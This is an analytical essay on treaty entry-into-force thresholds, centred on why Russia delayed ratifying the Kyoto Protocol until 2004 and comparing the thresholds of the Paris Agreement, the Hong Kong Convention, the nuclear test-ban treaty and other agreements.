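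Others had described an exchange before the summit. In January 2004 the European commissioner Günter Verheugen told a committee of the German parliament that Russia seemed to want a political package in which it would ratify in return for easier terms of entry to the WTO. In April the Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American research institute, recommended a similar bargain in which Russia would also accept higher gas prices. The day before the summit, the Moscow Times quoted Sergei Yastrzhembsky, Putin's envoy to the EU, as saying that ratification depended on the EU satisfying Russia's interests in other areas, such as the WTO.

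The most specific evidence comes from Alexander Golub, an economist at Environmental Defense. He told Henry and Sundstrom that his organisation had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU stopped insisting on world prices for gas. Golub's group had campaigned for ratification and had a reason to claim some credit. If he is right, the EU officials' denial could still be literally true, because the offer would have come from his group and not from a Russian official.

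McLean and Stone, in *The Kyoto Protocol*, go further and describe the deal as an outright exchange in which the EU backed down. That is probably too strong. Both sides had other reasons to settle after six years of talks, and the EU's demand that Russian industry pay the full export price may have been an opening position. The evidence fits a tacit understanding better than an explicit bargain. Putin let the Europeans see what he wanted, and they could later deny that they had given up a complaint important to their own chemical and metal producers to secure a climate treaty.

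The order of events is a problem for any version of the trade explanation. The EU signed in May and Russia ratified in November, so Russia could have kept the concession and gone on waiting. In June Valerii Bogomolov, a senior member of Putin's party, told a meeting in Berlin that Putin had said to him privately of the Protocol, "Probably we will have to adopt it some time, but neither soon, nor quickly."

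The EU could still delay Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, though. Russia needed agreements with other members, including the United States and China, and then had to settle its final terms with the whole membership, which included the EU. Russia did not join until 22 August 2012, after another settlement with the EU in December 2010 over timber duties and rail freight.

The EU's trade concessions to Russia had one advantage over the forest credits of 2001, because they left every country's emission target unchanged. But to obtain ratification, the EU gave up part of its demand that Russia raise gas prices to world levels. McLean and Stone point out that this increase would have cut Russia's emissions far more than the Protocol did.

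### Seven weeks in autumn 2004

The Russian government decided on 30 September 2004 to send the Protocol to parliament, and did so on 7 October. According to RFE/RL's *Trading Hot Air For WTO Support*, the chairman of the foreign affairs committee in the Duma, the lower house, had said that three committees would need to report and could not finish before the end of the year. The chairman of the economic policy committee expected a decision no earlier than spring 2005.

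On 12 October Putin said publicly that he hoped Canada's support would have a good effect on the debate. The committees then held brief hearings and approved the treaty one after another. The Duma voted for it on 22 October by 334 to 73, with two abstentions, and the Federation Council, the upper house, followed five days later by 139 to 1. Putin signed the law on 4 November according to Douma and Ratsiborinskaya, or on 5 November according to McLean and Stone. Russia deposited its instrument of ratification on 18 November.

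The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or body whose consent is needed to change a policy. Russia formally had several, since both houses of parliament and the president had to approve a treaty, but in practice Putin was the only one. His party dominated the Duma, and the upper house had become much more loyal to him after a reform in 2000. The public debate among ministries, scientists and companies therefore reveals little about how the decision was made, because none of these groups could make or prevent it.

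The ministries were divided. The energy ministry hoped that foreign investors would modernise Russian power plants in return for emission credits. The economic development ministry became less enthusiastic in 2002, when it realised that the energy ministry might manage those projects. The natural resources ministry worried about limits on mining and drilling. One official told Henry and Sundstrom that opinion was roughly balanced until Illarionov's attacks, after which supporters fell silent or changed their minds.

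The timing of Putin's decision suggests that these divisions did not cause the delay. A former energy official recalled that opinion in his ministry, the treaty's steadiest supporter, had turned against ratification just before Putin decided in favour. Once Putin announced his decision, almost every ministry supported it, and Henry and Sundstrom later struggled to find one that would admit to past doubts.

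Parliament may have mattered more in 2003. Eurasia Daily Monitor argues that sending the Protocol to the Duma before the December 2003 election would have been risky, because nationalists objected to "selling our clean air" and oil and metals exporters lobbied against it. That could explain why Putin gave no date at the Moscow conference, but it cannot explain the eleven months between the election and ratification, when his party had a secure majority.

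Putin's control also helped him bargain. He could let Illarionov attack the treaty for a year without committing himself, and foreign governments could not tell whether the adviser was speaking for the president. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya think the hostility was probably a tactic. Illarionov seems to have meant what he said, since he went on denouncing the Protocol after Russia had ratified and there was nothing left to bargain for, but Putin could use his attacks whether or not they were sincere.

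### Income and image

Income from allowances explains why ratification was acceptable to Russia, but not why it happened when it did. Russia had held a surplus since 1997, and its likely value had fallen by the time Putin decided. Yuri Safonov, an economist who supported the treaty, told Henry and Sundstrom that the sums looked small beside Russia's income from oil. The government was also slow to prepare for trading, though it would probably have hurried if it had ratified for the money. It submitted its first complete emissions inventory only in early 2007, the last Annex I country to do so, and adopted rules for foreign investment projects that May.

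Some companies did want the money from selling credits. The National Carbon Union, a business group whose members produced more than a third of Russia's greenhouse gases, lobbied for ratification, and Gazprom and the electricity monopoly supported it. In June 2005 the monopoly agreed to sell credits to Denmark, which would invest 20 million euros in two Russian power plants. Support from such large companies made Putin's choice easier, although they had also supported ratification while he was delaying.

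Several people close to the debate believed that Putin cared most about Russia's reputation. Shortly before ratification, German Gref, the economic development minister, said the Kremlin saw ratifying mainly as a symbolic gesture to improve Russia's image. European leaders raised the subject with Putin constantly, partly because environmental groups in Russia had asked their European colleagues to press for it. Ratification could win little credit at home. In a 2003 survey for Greenpeace, which concentrated on remote towns and villages, 81 per cent of people had never heard of the Protocol.

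Putin did not ratify before Johannesburg, and he disappointed the world's climate officials by hosting their conference in Moscow without announcing a date. A president who mainly wanted international approval would have done better to take one of those opportunities. Henry and Sundstrom conclude that image mattered but that the opportunity for a trade concession decided the timing. Their evidence comes largely from campaigners, officials and business representatives, not from Putin's inner circle, so it is better on the pressures he faced than on his reasons. Still, the trade explanation is the only one of the four that involves a change in May 2004.

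Poland's case suggests how much depended on what the EU could offer or withhold. Poland had an active parliament and a real domestic debate, which in theory should have helped it demand concessions, but it wanted to join the EU, and candidates had to ratify the environmental treaties that the EU belonged to. McLean and Stone found that, among countries with targets, applicants for EU membership accepted stricter terms than otherwise similar countries, and that expected difficulty in ratifying did not get any country a better target. Russia was not a candidate, so the EU could not make ratification a condition of membership and had to find something else that Putin wanted.

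## What happened while the Protocol waited, and after it took effect

The Protocol entered into force 2,624 days after governments adopted it. Russia alone held it up for 706 of those days, a little over a quarter of the wait.

| Period | Days | Share of the wait (per cent) | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 1997 – 10 November 2001 | 1,430 | 54 | Unfinished rules |
| 10 November 2001 – 13 December 2002 | 398 | 15 | Ratification procedures at home |
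| 13 December 2002 – 18 November 2004 | 706 | 27 | The share condition, which depended on Russia |
| 18 November 2004 – 16 February 2005 | 90 | 3 | The waiting period in Article 25 |

### Where the seven years went

According to United Nations records, 43 states had ratified the Protocol when the Marrakesh conference settled the rules on 10 November 2001. Romania was the only one listed in the reference table of emissions. Its share was 1.2 per cent, so the Protocol would not have been in force that day even with a threshold of 2 per cent.

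The Czech Republic ratified five days later, and 24 more countries in the table followed within thirteen months, bringing the total to 40.5 per cent. This timing suggests that governments had been waiting for the rules. The threshold gave them no reason to wait, since a state that ratified early was not bound until enough others had joined.

The two causes overlap slightly. Japan, Canada, Australia and Russia had not yet ratified in 2001 and used this to press for easier rules. They would have had less leverage without the share condition. But the negotiators had already missed their deadline at The Hague in November 2000, before the American withdrawal gave these countries the power to block the Protocol. The threshold can therefore explain at most part of the last year of rule-making.

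The year after Marrakesh was mostly ordinary parliamentary work. If Russia had ratified before Poland did, the Protocol would have entered into force on 13 March 2003, 23 months earlier than it did.

Because the text had fixed the target period as 2008 to 2012, the delay left governments less than three years to prepare under a treaty in force, instead of nearly five. In *Keeping major players onside will be key to making success of Kyoto* (June 2002), Legge pointed out that Russia could ratify at any time over the next decade, and that every earlier ratifier would then suddenly owe its cuts. In the meantime, a government that had ratified could not safely assume that the treaty would never take effect, but it could not tell its industries that the target was law either.

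### Acting before the treaty was in force

Countries could still cut emissions in the meantime. At Gothenburg in 2001, the EU's members promised to meet their Kyoto targets whether or not the Protocol took effect. If Russia believed them, the promise should have weakened its bargaining position, because Europe would make its cuts anyway while Russia would have no treaty under which to sell allowances. Legge doubted that European businesses and some member states would accept limits from a treaty that was not in force while their competitors faced none. European governments' efforts to persuade Moscow to ratify suggest that they had doubts too.

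Governments also started the Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) before the Protocol took effect. The CDM lets investors earn credits by paying for projects that cut emissions in developing countries, and developed countries can count those credits towards their targets. The decisions published with UNFCCC's *Decision 15/CP.7* (2001) gave it a "prompt start". The Protocol legally had no parties yet and so could not hold a meeting of them, so the conference of the 1992 convention, which was in force, took over that meeting's powers. The conference elected a ten-member board at Marrakesh and told it to begin work at once, under the same rules that would apply later.

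The arrangement allowed for the Protocol not yet being in force in two other ways. Any party to the convention could nominate board members, even a country that had rejected the Protocol, but once the Protocol took effect, the parties would replace members from countries that had not ratified it. Projects begun since 2000 could also earn credits for reductions made before they were registered, if developers submitted the projects before 31 December 2005. Investors could therefore start early without losing those credits, although the credits would be worth little if Russia never ratified.

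The board spent three years approving methods and the firms that would check projects. It registered its first project, which captured methane from a landfill in the state of Rio de Janeiro, on 18 November 2004. UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism takes off* (2004) notes that Russia's ratification arrived on the same day.

The number of registered projects grew much faster afterwards. The board registered 225 projects between late November 2005 and 21 July 2006, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Executive Board of the clean development mechanism* (2006). By October 2008 the total was 1,186, and the 2008 edition projected that they would produce about 1.3 billion credits, each worth a tonne of carbon dioxide.

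Entry into force probably caused part of this surge. In UNFCCC's *CDM Management Plan* (2005), the board wrote that governments and businesses were now certain that the mechanism was established. But developers also had reason to hurry because the deadline for backdated credits was the end of 2005, and nobody knew whether credits would have any value after 2012. The board had received only $3.9 million of the $14.2 million it needed through 2006. The early start produced a working institution, but most of the investment came only once the treaty was in force.

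The EU put a price on carbon through its own law, *Directive 2003/87/EC*, which created an emissions trading scheme for industry. The directive is dated 13 October 2003, two weeks after Putin declined in Moscow to say when Russia would ratify. Member states had until the end of that year to write it into national law.

Under the scheme, each government caps emissions from every installation covered. A plant that emits less than its cap can sell the difference, and one that emits more must buy allowances or pay a fine. Energy News Bulletin's *EU launches carbon trading scheme* reported that the scheme covered about 12,000 installations, responsible for almost half of Europe's emissions. Trading began on 1 January 2005, 46 days before the Protocol entered into force.

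The EU Emissions Trading Scheme was based on EU law, so it did not depend on ratification by Russia or any other country. Its design still assumed that the Protocol would take effect. Zemo's *EU Emissions Trading Scheme comes into force* (2005) reports that the second phase would run from 2008 to 2012 to match the Kyoto targets. According to Climate Change Laws of the World's *EU Emission Trading Scheme (EU ETS)* (2003), a further directive in 2004 made Kyoto project credits compatible with the scheme, which gave the CDM a large group of potential buyers.

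### What states owed in the meantime

International law places a limited duty on states before a treaty enters into force. Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges them to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1980).

For a state that has signed but not ratified, this duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join, as the United States did when it rejected the Protocol in March 2001. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention either, although it accepts much of the convention as customary law. A state that has ratified keeps the duty while it waits, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The article does not define undue delay. Fiji, which had ratified in September 1998, might have argued by 2004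 that the delay was undue.

The question hardly mattered in practice, because Article 18 required so little and did not oblige any country to start cutting emissions. Kyoto's targets applied only from 2008, so a country whose emissions rose in 2003 could still meet its target later. It would have had to do something much more drastic to defeat the treaty's purpose.

### What changed on 16 February 2005

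When the Protocol took effect, it bound 33 countries with emission targets. Liechtenstein, Monaco, Croatia and Australia joined them over the next three years, making 37. At their first meeting, in late 2005, the parties took over the CDM from the convention's conference and adopted the Marrakesh rules.

They also set up the compliance system, whose enforcement branch can rule on whether a country has met its target, on the reporting needed to check this, and on the country's right to trade emissions. For other duties under the Protocol, the system offers only advice and help. Governments had left undecided at Bonn whether the penalties would be legally binding. Making them binding would have required an amendment to the Protocol, which the parties never adopted.

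The main penalty, a smaller allowance in the next period, also had little effect on a country that refused another target. Losing the right to sell allowances was a more immediate threat, but mainly to countries that had some to sell.

No country received this penalty for missing its target, because all those still in the Protocol met theirs. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) uses the final emissions and trading data, which became available at the end of 2015. It reports that only nine of the 36 countries that took part throughout emitted more than their targets allowed: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. They made up the difference with allowances and credits from elsewhere.

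Together the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their targets allowed, and most of that margin did not come from climate policy. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that surplus allowances from the economic collapse in the former communist countries came to 2.2 billion tonnes a year, and that the forest and land-use rules contributed another 0.4 billion. They stress that the group would still have complied if only one of these had been absent. Without both, it would have missed its combined target by about 0.2 billion tonnes a year, if the two estimates do not overlap. Credits from the CDM, at 0.3 billion tonnes a year, could just have covered that gap.

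If the United States and Canada had taken part, they would have reduced the margin by a net 1 billion tonnes a year. Buyers would then have needed much of the surplus that Russia and its neighbours had hoped to sell.

### Did the Protocol reduce emissions?

A country can meet its target without doing anything in response to it. To measure the Protocol's effect, economists have to estimate what emissions would have been without it, and their estimates differ.

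Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, found that accepting a binding target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent. Countries may have accepted targets because their emissions were going to fall anyway, so Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would commit to Kyoto. Court membership should not itself affect emissions, so any difference in emissions that it predicts should be due to Kyoto. The method fails if joining the court is correlated with something else that affects emissions, such as a shift away from heavy industry.

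They also counted the emissions from producing the goods each country consumed, including imports. This carbon footprint did not fall. Countries with targets imported a larger share of the emissions behind their consumption, so some of the emissions they appeared to cut had probably moved abroad. For the climate, the footprint matters more than the 7 per cent, because a tonne of emissions does the same harm wherever it comes from. This is also what free-rider theory predicts when a treaty leaves large producers without targets.

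Nada Maamoun similarly estimated that emissions in ratifying countries were about 7 per cent lower than in a "No-Kyoto" scenario, according to Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*. She used a form of the synthetic control method, which builds a stand-in for a country from places without targets whose emissions had previously followed a similar path. The estimated effect is the later difference in emissions between the country and its stand-in.

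Almer and Winkler used the same general method in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* and reached the opposite conclusion. They found "very little evidence" of a reduction among the major emitters with targets. When they first studied seven of these countries, they could reject the possibility of no effect only for Britain. The results may conflict less than they appear to, because Maamoun estimated an average over many countries, while Almer and Winkler looked for effects in individual ones, where a change of 7 per cent is hard to distinguish from ordinary errors in the stand-in.

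The newest estimate is the largest and probably the least useful for judging the targets. Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026), in *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, used data on 197 countries from 1990 to 2020 and found that ratification lowered carbon dioxide emissions by about 9 per cent. Their method accounts for countries ratifying in different years. It uses countries that had not yet ratified to predict what the ratifying countries would have emitted without ratification, given their population and income, and compares that prediction with their actual emissions.

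But it counts every ratification alike. Fiji and China appear beside Germany, although most ratifying countries accepted no target at all. An effect averaged over all of them cannot be the effect of binding targets, and the model includes few other things that might explain it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that omitted variables may have biased their results. (They also describe the 55 per cent condition as a share of global greenhouse gas emissions.)

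None of these studies isolates the effect of entry into force. The Protocol became binding on almost all the countries with targets on the same day, six weeks after the EU scheme began, so comparing those countries cannot separate the effect of entry into force from that of the scheme. Aichele and Felbermayr's data end in 2007, before the targets applied. If their 7 per cent estimate is right, countries had started to act before they had to, and some probably before the treaty was in force.

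Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, estimate that the scheme cut CO2 emissions by about 1.2 billion tons, or 3.8 per cent, between 2008 and 2016. That is almost half of the reduction EU governments had promised under Kyoto. The EU could have run the scheme without Russia's ratification, but it designed the scheme to meet its Kyoto targets. The cut is therefore better evidence that the Protocol itself influenced policy than that its entry into force did.

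### The limits of the threshold

The 55 per cent condition ensured that countries with a large share of emissions would start together, but it could not bind countries that stayed out, such as the United States.

The entry-into-force condition also did not stop countries from leaving. A country could give notice of withdrawal at any time after the Protocol had bound it for three years, and the withdrawal took effect a year after the notice. Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011 and left on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the target period ended. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said staying would have cost Canada 14 billion dollars.

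Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal ends a state's duty to keep performing a treaty but does not cancel obligations that have already arisen. Canada's target covered its emissions over the whole five-year commitment period, and countries could still buy allowances after the period ended, so nobody could yet have found Canada in breach when it withdrew.

Canada's departure reduced the members' share of the emissions in the reference table from 63.9 to 60.6 per cent. If Russia had left as well, the share would have fallen to 43.2 per cent, well below the level needed to bring the Protocol into force, but the Protocol would still have bound the remaining parties. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because it has fewer parties than it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty says otherwise. Article 55 covers only the number of parties,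 not their share of emissions. But Article 54 allows a treaty to end under its own terms or with the consent of all its parties, and a fall in the share meets neither condition.

This rule weakens the incentive that a threshold creates. In the earlier example of ten equal states, if nine join a treaty with a threshold of nine, each gains 1.25. If one then leaves and the treaty survives, the other eight keep cutting emissions, and the state that left gains 2 without making any cuts. If the treaty ended whenever membership fell below nine, that state would gain nothing. The threat of collapse therefore discourages states from staying out before the treaty takes effect, but disappears afterward. Keeping the threat would have a drawback, since any one of the nine members could then end the treaty by leaving.

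Russia could avoid further targets without withdrawing. When it ratified, it declared that it would decide on its participation after seeing the outcome of negotiations on post-2012 targets, which were to begin in 2005. Governments agreed a second set of targets, for 2013 to 2020, at Doha in December 2012. Russia, Japan and New Zealand remained parties but took no new targets. The countries that accepted them had produced only about 34 per cent of the emissions in the reference table. The concessions that helped to secure Russia's ratification had therefore secured its participation in only one five-year target period, for which it did not have to cut emissions.

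The Doha Amendment, which contained the new targets, had no emissions-share condition, so no large emitter could block it alone. It needed acceptance by 144 of the Protocol's 192 parties and took eight years to enter into force, longer than the Protocol itself had taken. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

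## Thresholds in other treaties and ways round a holdout

Negotiators had used a share condition before Kyoto and have since tried several other ways of deciding whose ratification a treaty needs. The five treaties below weight states by consumption, emissions or ship tonnage, name them individually, or simply count them.

| Treaty | Rule | Adopted | In force | Who could block it | Position in 2026 |
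|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 11 parties with two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the chemicals it controls | 1987 | 1989 | The United States or the European Community, with a partner such as Japan | 198 parties |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 states named in an annex | 1996 | Not in force | Any one of the 44 | 179 ratifications, 35 of them from the 44 |
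| Paris Agreement (climate) | 55 parties with 55 per cent of world greenhouse gas emissions | 2015 | 2016 | Three or more of the largest emitters | 194 parties, after the United States left in January |
| Hong Kong Convention (ship recycling) | 15 states with 40 per cent of world shipping tonnage, and enough recycling capacity for their fleets | 2009 | 2025 | Flag states with over 60 per cent of tonnage, or the main ship-recycling countries | 24 parties by mid-2025, and more since |
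| High Seas Treaty (marine life in international waters) | 60 parties | 2023 | 2026 | No state or small group | In force since 17 January |

A treaty that requires a larger share does not necessarily take longer to enter into force. The Montreal Protocol required two-thirds and took 15 months, while the Hong Kong Convention required 40 per cent and took 16 years.

The High Seas Treaty needed sixty ratifications, from any states, to enter into force. It received the sixtieth in September 2025 and took effect 120 days later. No single state could hold it up, but the rule did not ensure that the states with the most ships and money would be among the sixty, and the United States has signed without ratifying. A simple count suits duties that a state can usefully perform whatever other states do, such as protecting human rights. A student paper, *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force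 Thresholds* (Diallo 2014), found that only one of 21 human rights treaties required particular states or groups to ratify.

### Why the Paris Agreement took eleven months

The Paris Agreement entered into force 328 days after its adoption on 12 December 2015, compared with 2,624 days for Kyoto. Both thresholds required 55 parties and 55 per cent of emissions, but Paris counted all greenhouse gases from all countries. China accounted for 20.1 per cent of the total, the United States 17.9, the EU's members 12.1, Russia 7.5, India 4.1 and Japan 3.8. No two countries could have blocked the agreement, but China and the United States could have done so with the EU, or narrowly with Russia, for a combined 45.5 per cent.

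China and the United States ratified the Paris Agreement together on 3 September 2016. By 4 October the ratifying countries accounted for 52.1 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. Canada, seven EU members and a few others deposited their instruments the next day, which raised the total to 58.8 per cent and brought the agreement into force thirty days later.

The EU members took the total over the threshold, but they were in no position to demand anything in return, because only 2.9 percentage points were missing and either Japan or Russia could have supplied them alone.

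The ratification dates and official shares can be used to test how much the wider base mattered. The table below gives the date on which the share condition would have been met if certain countries had refused to ratify and all the others had ratified when they did. The right-hand column uses the Paris figures but counts only Annex I countries, as Kyoto did.

| Countries refusing | All countries' emissions counted | Only Annex I emissions counted |
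|---|---|---|
| None | 5 October 2016 | 7 October 2016 |
| United States | 8 November 2016 | 7 October 2019 |
| China | 10 or 11 November 2016 | 7 October 2016 |
| United States and China | 7 October 2019 | 7 October 2019 |

Given the actual ratification dates, the wider base saved two days. It would have mattered more if the United States had refused to ratify, as it did with Kyoto. The delay would then have been about a month, whereas with an Annex I base the agreement would again have depended on Russia and waited three years. If China had also refused, Russia could again have blocked the agreement even with the wider base, because the remaining countries held 62.0 per cent of emissions, including Russia's 7.5 per cent.

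If Washington or Beijing had refused, other governments might well have hesitated, especially their competitors. The calculation leaves this out, so it may make the threshold look easier to meet than it would have been.

The joint ratification supplied 38 of the required 55 percentage points and partly met the US Senate's old objection that developing countries had no duties. The two governments had announced in April 2016 that they would sign, and each had political reasons to want the other to join, so the threshold did not bring about their joint ratification. But the rule did give China's ratification weight, which Kyoto's share condition had not done.

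Self-chosen targets probably explain most of the Paris Agreement's speed in taking effect. Each country sets its own emission target, and missing it breaks no legal obligation, so the Obama administration could treat the agreement as one that did not need the Senate's approval. Governments also had less reason to see the detailed rules before they ratified. Waiting for rules took up more than half of Kyoto's delay, but governments adopted most of the Paris rules only in December 2018, after the agreement had taken effect.

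The last difference is the waiting period, which is 30 days for Paris and was 90 for Kyoto. With Kyoto's waiting period and emissions base, Paris would have entered into force on 5 January 2017 instead of 4 November 2016. Given the actual ratification dates, the design of the threshold accounts for about two months of the difference of more than six years in how long the two treaties took to enter into force.

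Those two months could have mattered because Donald Trump, who had promised to leave the agreement, won the American presidential election on 8 November 2016. The agreement was already in force, and no party may give notice of withdrawal in its first three years, so the United States could not leave until November 2020. It rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026.

### Weighting states by ships

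Shipping treaties often weight states by the tonnage of the ships registered under their flags. The Hong Kong Convention, which sets safety and environmental standards for breaking up old ships, also required a minimum recycling capacity before it could enter into force, so that its members would have somewhere to send their ships. According to *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023), published by the UN's shipping agency, IMO, the members' combined capacity had to equal at least 3 per cent of their tonnage.

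The party-count condition was easy to meet. An undated IMO status list shows 17 states, two more than necessary, with only 29.77 per cent of tonnage. Liberia, one of the largest flag states, and Bangladesh, one of the largest ship-recycling countries, then joined on 26 June 2023. That brought the totals to 22 states, 45.81 per cent of tonnage and recycling capacity of 3.31 per cent.

The recycling condition depended on the members' own tonnage, so every flag state that joined without shipyards raised the amount of recycling the treaty needed. The 22 states recycled 23.8 million tonnes a year, or 3.31 per cent of their combined fleet, which implies a fleet of about 720 million tonnes. That much recycling would have met the condition only for a combined fleet of up to about 795 million tonnes, or 50.5 per cent of the world fleet. If another large flag state had joined before Bangladesh did,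 it could have moved the convention further from entry into force.

Bangladesh also benefited, by getting help to meet the convention's standards. Since 2015 Norway has spent about 4 million dollars on an IMO-run project there, which has trained 900 shipyard workers and others. IMO says the project played a significant part in the decision to join, though it is assessing its own work. The help was cheap, and unlike the forest credits of 2001, it made compliance easier without weakening anyone's obligations.

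The Hong Kong Convention entered into force after a fixed two-year wait. By then it had 24 parties with 57.15 per cent of world tonnage, according to IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force*. Lithuania and Latvia joined in May 2026, according to *Hong Kong International Convention for the safe and environmentally sound recycling*, a page of Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

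According to Maritime Professionals, the 2010 version of a convention on compensation for accidents with hazardous cargo needs 12 states to enter into force, including any four with at least 2 million units of tonnage each. No large flag state is indispensable, because the convention does not require a share of world tonnage and any four such states will do. The ratifying states must also have received 40 million tonnes of the relevant cargo in the previous year.

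The cargo condition had helped to keep the convention's first version, adopted in 1996, from taking effect. Fourteen states joined that version, but most never submitted their cargo figures, so nobody could show that the condition had been met. In 2010, negotiators therefore required states to submit the figures when they ratified. Four ratifications in April 2026 met the party-count condition, according to the HNS Convention (2026) website, and Maritime Professionals reports that the cargo condition has now been met too. Kyoto's drafters had dealt with the same problem by using only figures that countries had already reported.

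### A veto for 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that the treaty will take effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time.

Several nuclear powers, including Britain, China and Russia, did not want to give up testing unless every state that might build a bomb was bound too. India objected to being on the list and blocked consensus at the negotiating conference in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty still could not enter into force without India's ratification.

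Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026 (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*). Of those ratifications, 144 come from states outside the list and do not affect when the treaty enters into force. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026) names the nine listed states whose ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023.

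A rule like this would be fragile even if all 44 governments wanted the treaty. If each had a 95 per cent chance of getting it through its parliament and keeping it ratified, there would be only about a 10 per cent chance that all 44 would succeed.

With nine states missing, though, none of them is pivotal in the way Russia was. Offering one state concessions to ratify would not bring the treaty into force while the other eight stayed out, and each would do better to wait until it was the last. The holdouts instead point to one another. According to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, Egypt says that calling for entry into force is not viable without also addressing universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Israel is one of the few states outside that treaty. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* explains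 that Russia revoked its ratification to put itself on the same footing as the United States. An older article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that supports the treaty, quotes a prediction that China would probably ratify if the United States did.

The treaty's organisation began work without waiting for them. The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996, and its staff started in Vienna the following March. They are building a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries to detect the shock waves, sound and radioactive particles from an explosion. By the end of 2025 they had certified 293 of the stations, and governments already receive the data.

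Some of the holdouts help to run it. The staff certified a Chinese station in 2025. Russia finished the last of its 32 facilities in December 2023, shortly after revoking its ratification, according to Chernenko's interview with Robert Floyd, the commission's head, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*.

The treaty would let experts inspect the site of a suspected test, but only once it is in force. Floyd describes an exercise in Namibia in which about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearse such an inspection. The commission also depends on funding from governments that the treaty does not yet bind. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* reports that some have fallen behind on their payments, while the budget is frozen in cash terms.

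States have carried out fewer than a dozen nuclear tests in the past thirty years, after more than 2,000 in the previous fifty. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, carried out all the confirmed tests since it opened for signature. The treaty is not the only reason for the decline, because most nuclear powers had stopped testing before it existed. The restraint is not secure either, since the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

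If entry into force is delayed, Article XIV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) lets the states that have ratified hold conferences on how to speed up the remaining ratifications. They have held 14, most recently in September 2025, but they cannot bring the treaty into force without the missing states. The draft declaration of the CTBT Article XIV Conference (2025) states that voluntary pauses in testing lack the treaty's "permanent and legally binding effect".

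### Clauses that weaken a holdout

As in the ten-state example, a holdout can demand much less if the others can go ahead without it. Negotiators have found several ways to arrange this, but most have drawbacks.

With provisional application, states carry out a treaty before it formally enters into force. To enter into force, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 needed acceptance by governments with 85 per cent of its members' foreign trade. The United States and Britain each held a fifth or more, so either could block it. Eight governments agreed to apply it provisionally from 1 January 1948, and others joined them. The agreement governed much of world trade until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, although it never formally entered into force. Provisional application let it start sooner, but governments could keep existing laws that broke many of its rules and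 could leave at 60 days' notice.

Provisional application also needs a state's consent, and governments have become warier of giving it. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ruled that provisional application had bound Russia to the whole treaty and ordered it to pay about 50 billion dollars to shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia challenged the award in court. A state that intends to hold out would now be unlikely to accept a provisional application clause.

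A treaty can deal with a holdout more directly by setting a second condition under which it can enter into force. The 2000 convention on tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific was to enter into force once three states north of the 20th parallel and seven south of it had ratified. The northern group included the big fishing nations, and two of them, Japan and South Korea, had voted against the text. But if three northern states had not ratified within three years, any 13 ratifications would be enough.

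The northern states did not ratify in time, the thirteenth instrument arrived in December 2003, and the convention took effect six months later. South Korea and China joined before the end of 2004 and Japan in 2005. Refusing could delay the convention by a few years at most, so it would not win these states many concessions, and once the convention was in force they had reason to want a say in how it divided the catch. This seems the neatest of the devices, though it worked partly because the fish were in or near the waters of the states that had already ratified.

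Another approach leaves the decision to the states that have ratified. The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 1994 set minimum numbers and voting shares for producing and consuming countries, with a lower set for provisional entry into force. If neither set was reached by September 1995, the UN Secretary-General was to invite the governments that had joined to decide whether to bring the agreement into force among themselves. Neither was reached, so the governments met in 1996 and put the agreement into force provisionally from 1 January 1997. Unlike the tuna clause, this one does not guarantee entry into force, so a large holdout can still hope that the other governments will decide not to go ahead.

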